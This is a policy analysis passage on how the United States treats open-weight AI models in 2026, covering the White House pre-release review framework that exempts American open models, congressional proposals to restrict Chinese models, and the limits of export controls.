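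Companies that sell closed models have a commercial motive to call open models dangerous, which is a reason to check their claims. Government testers have checked some of those claims. UK AISI, CAISI and the NCSC, which have no closed models to sell, all found evidence that open models can help attackers, but none concluded that a ban was the right response.

### American policy in December 2026

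The United States has no general ban on open-weight models, and its main system for reviewing powerful models does not cover American open-weight models. In June, Trump signed an executive order that allows the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed leading developers a framework for testing those models.

*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua that draws on American media, says the White House framework is voluntary and covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities jump. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026), so outsiders can't check where it sets the threshold for review.

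Under the exemption, the government gets an early look at models that their developers could later withdraw, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Irreversibility suggests the opposite policy. The exemption makes some sense while American open models remain well behind the closed frontier, but less if the gap is only about four months. It also avoids burdening small developers.

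Officials and legislators have mostly treated open weights as a matter of competition with China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But open-weight AI is missing from the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

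*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, though Z.ai was already on the list. Zhou expects Washington to rely on limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and stronger American competitors.

The House committees proposed much the same in November. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations to the government include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

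Such limits could protect agencies from hidden faults in a Chinese model, and Moonshot and Z.ai would lose some American customers. The limits would do little about misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a federal contract. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The data centres that run a model as large as K3 are one possible chokepoint, but there may be none for a model that runs on two desktop computers once its weights are published.
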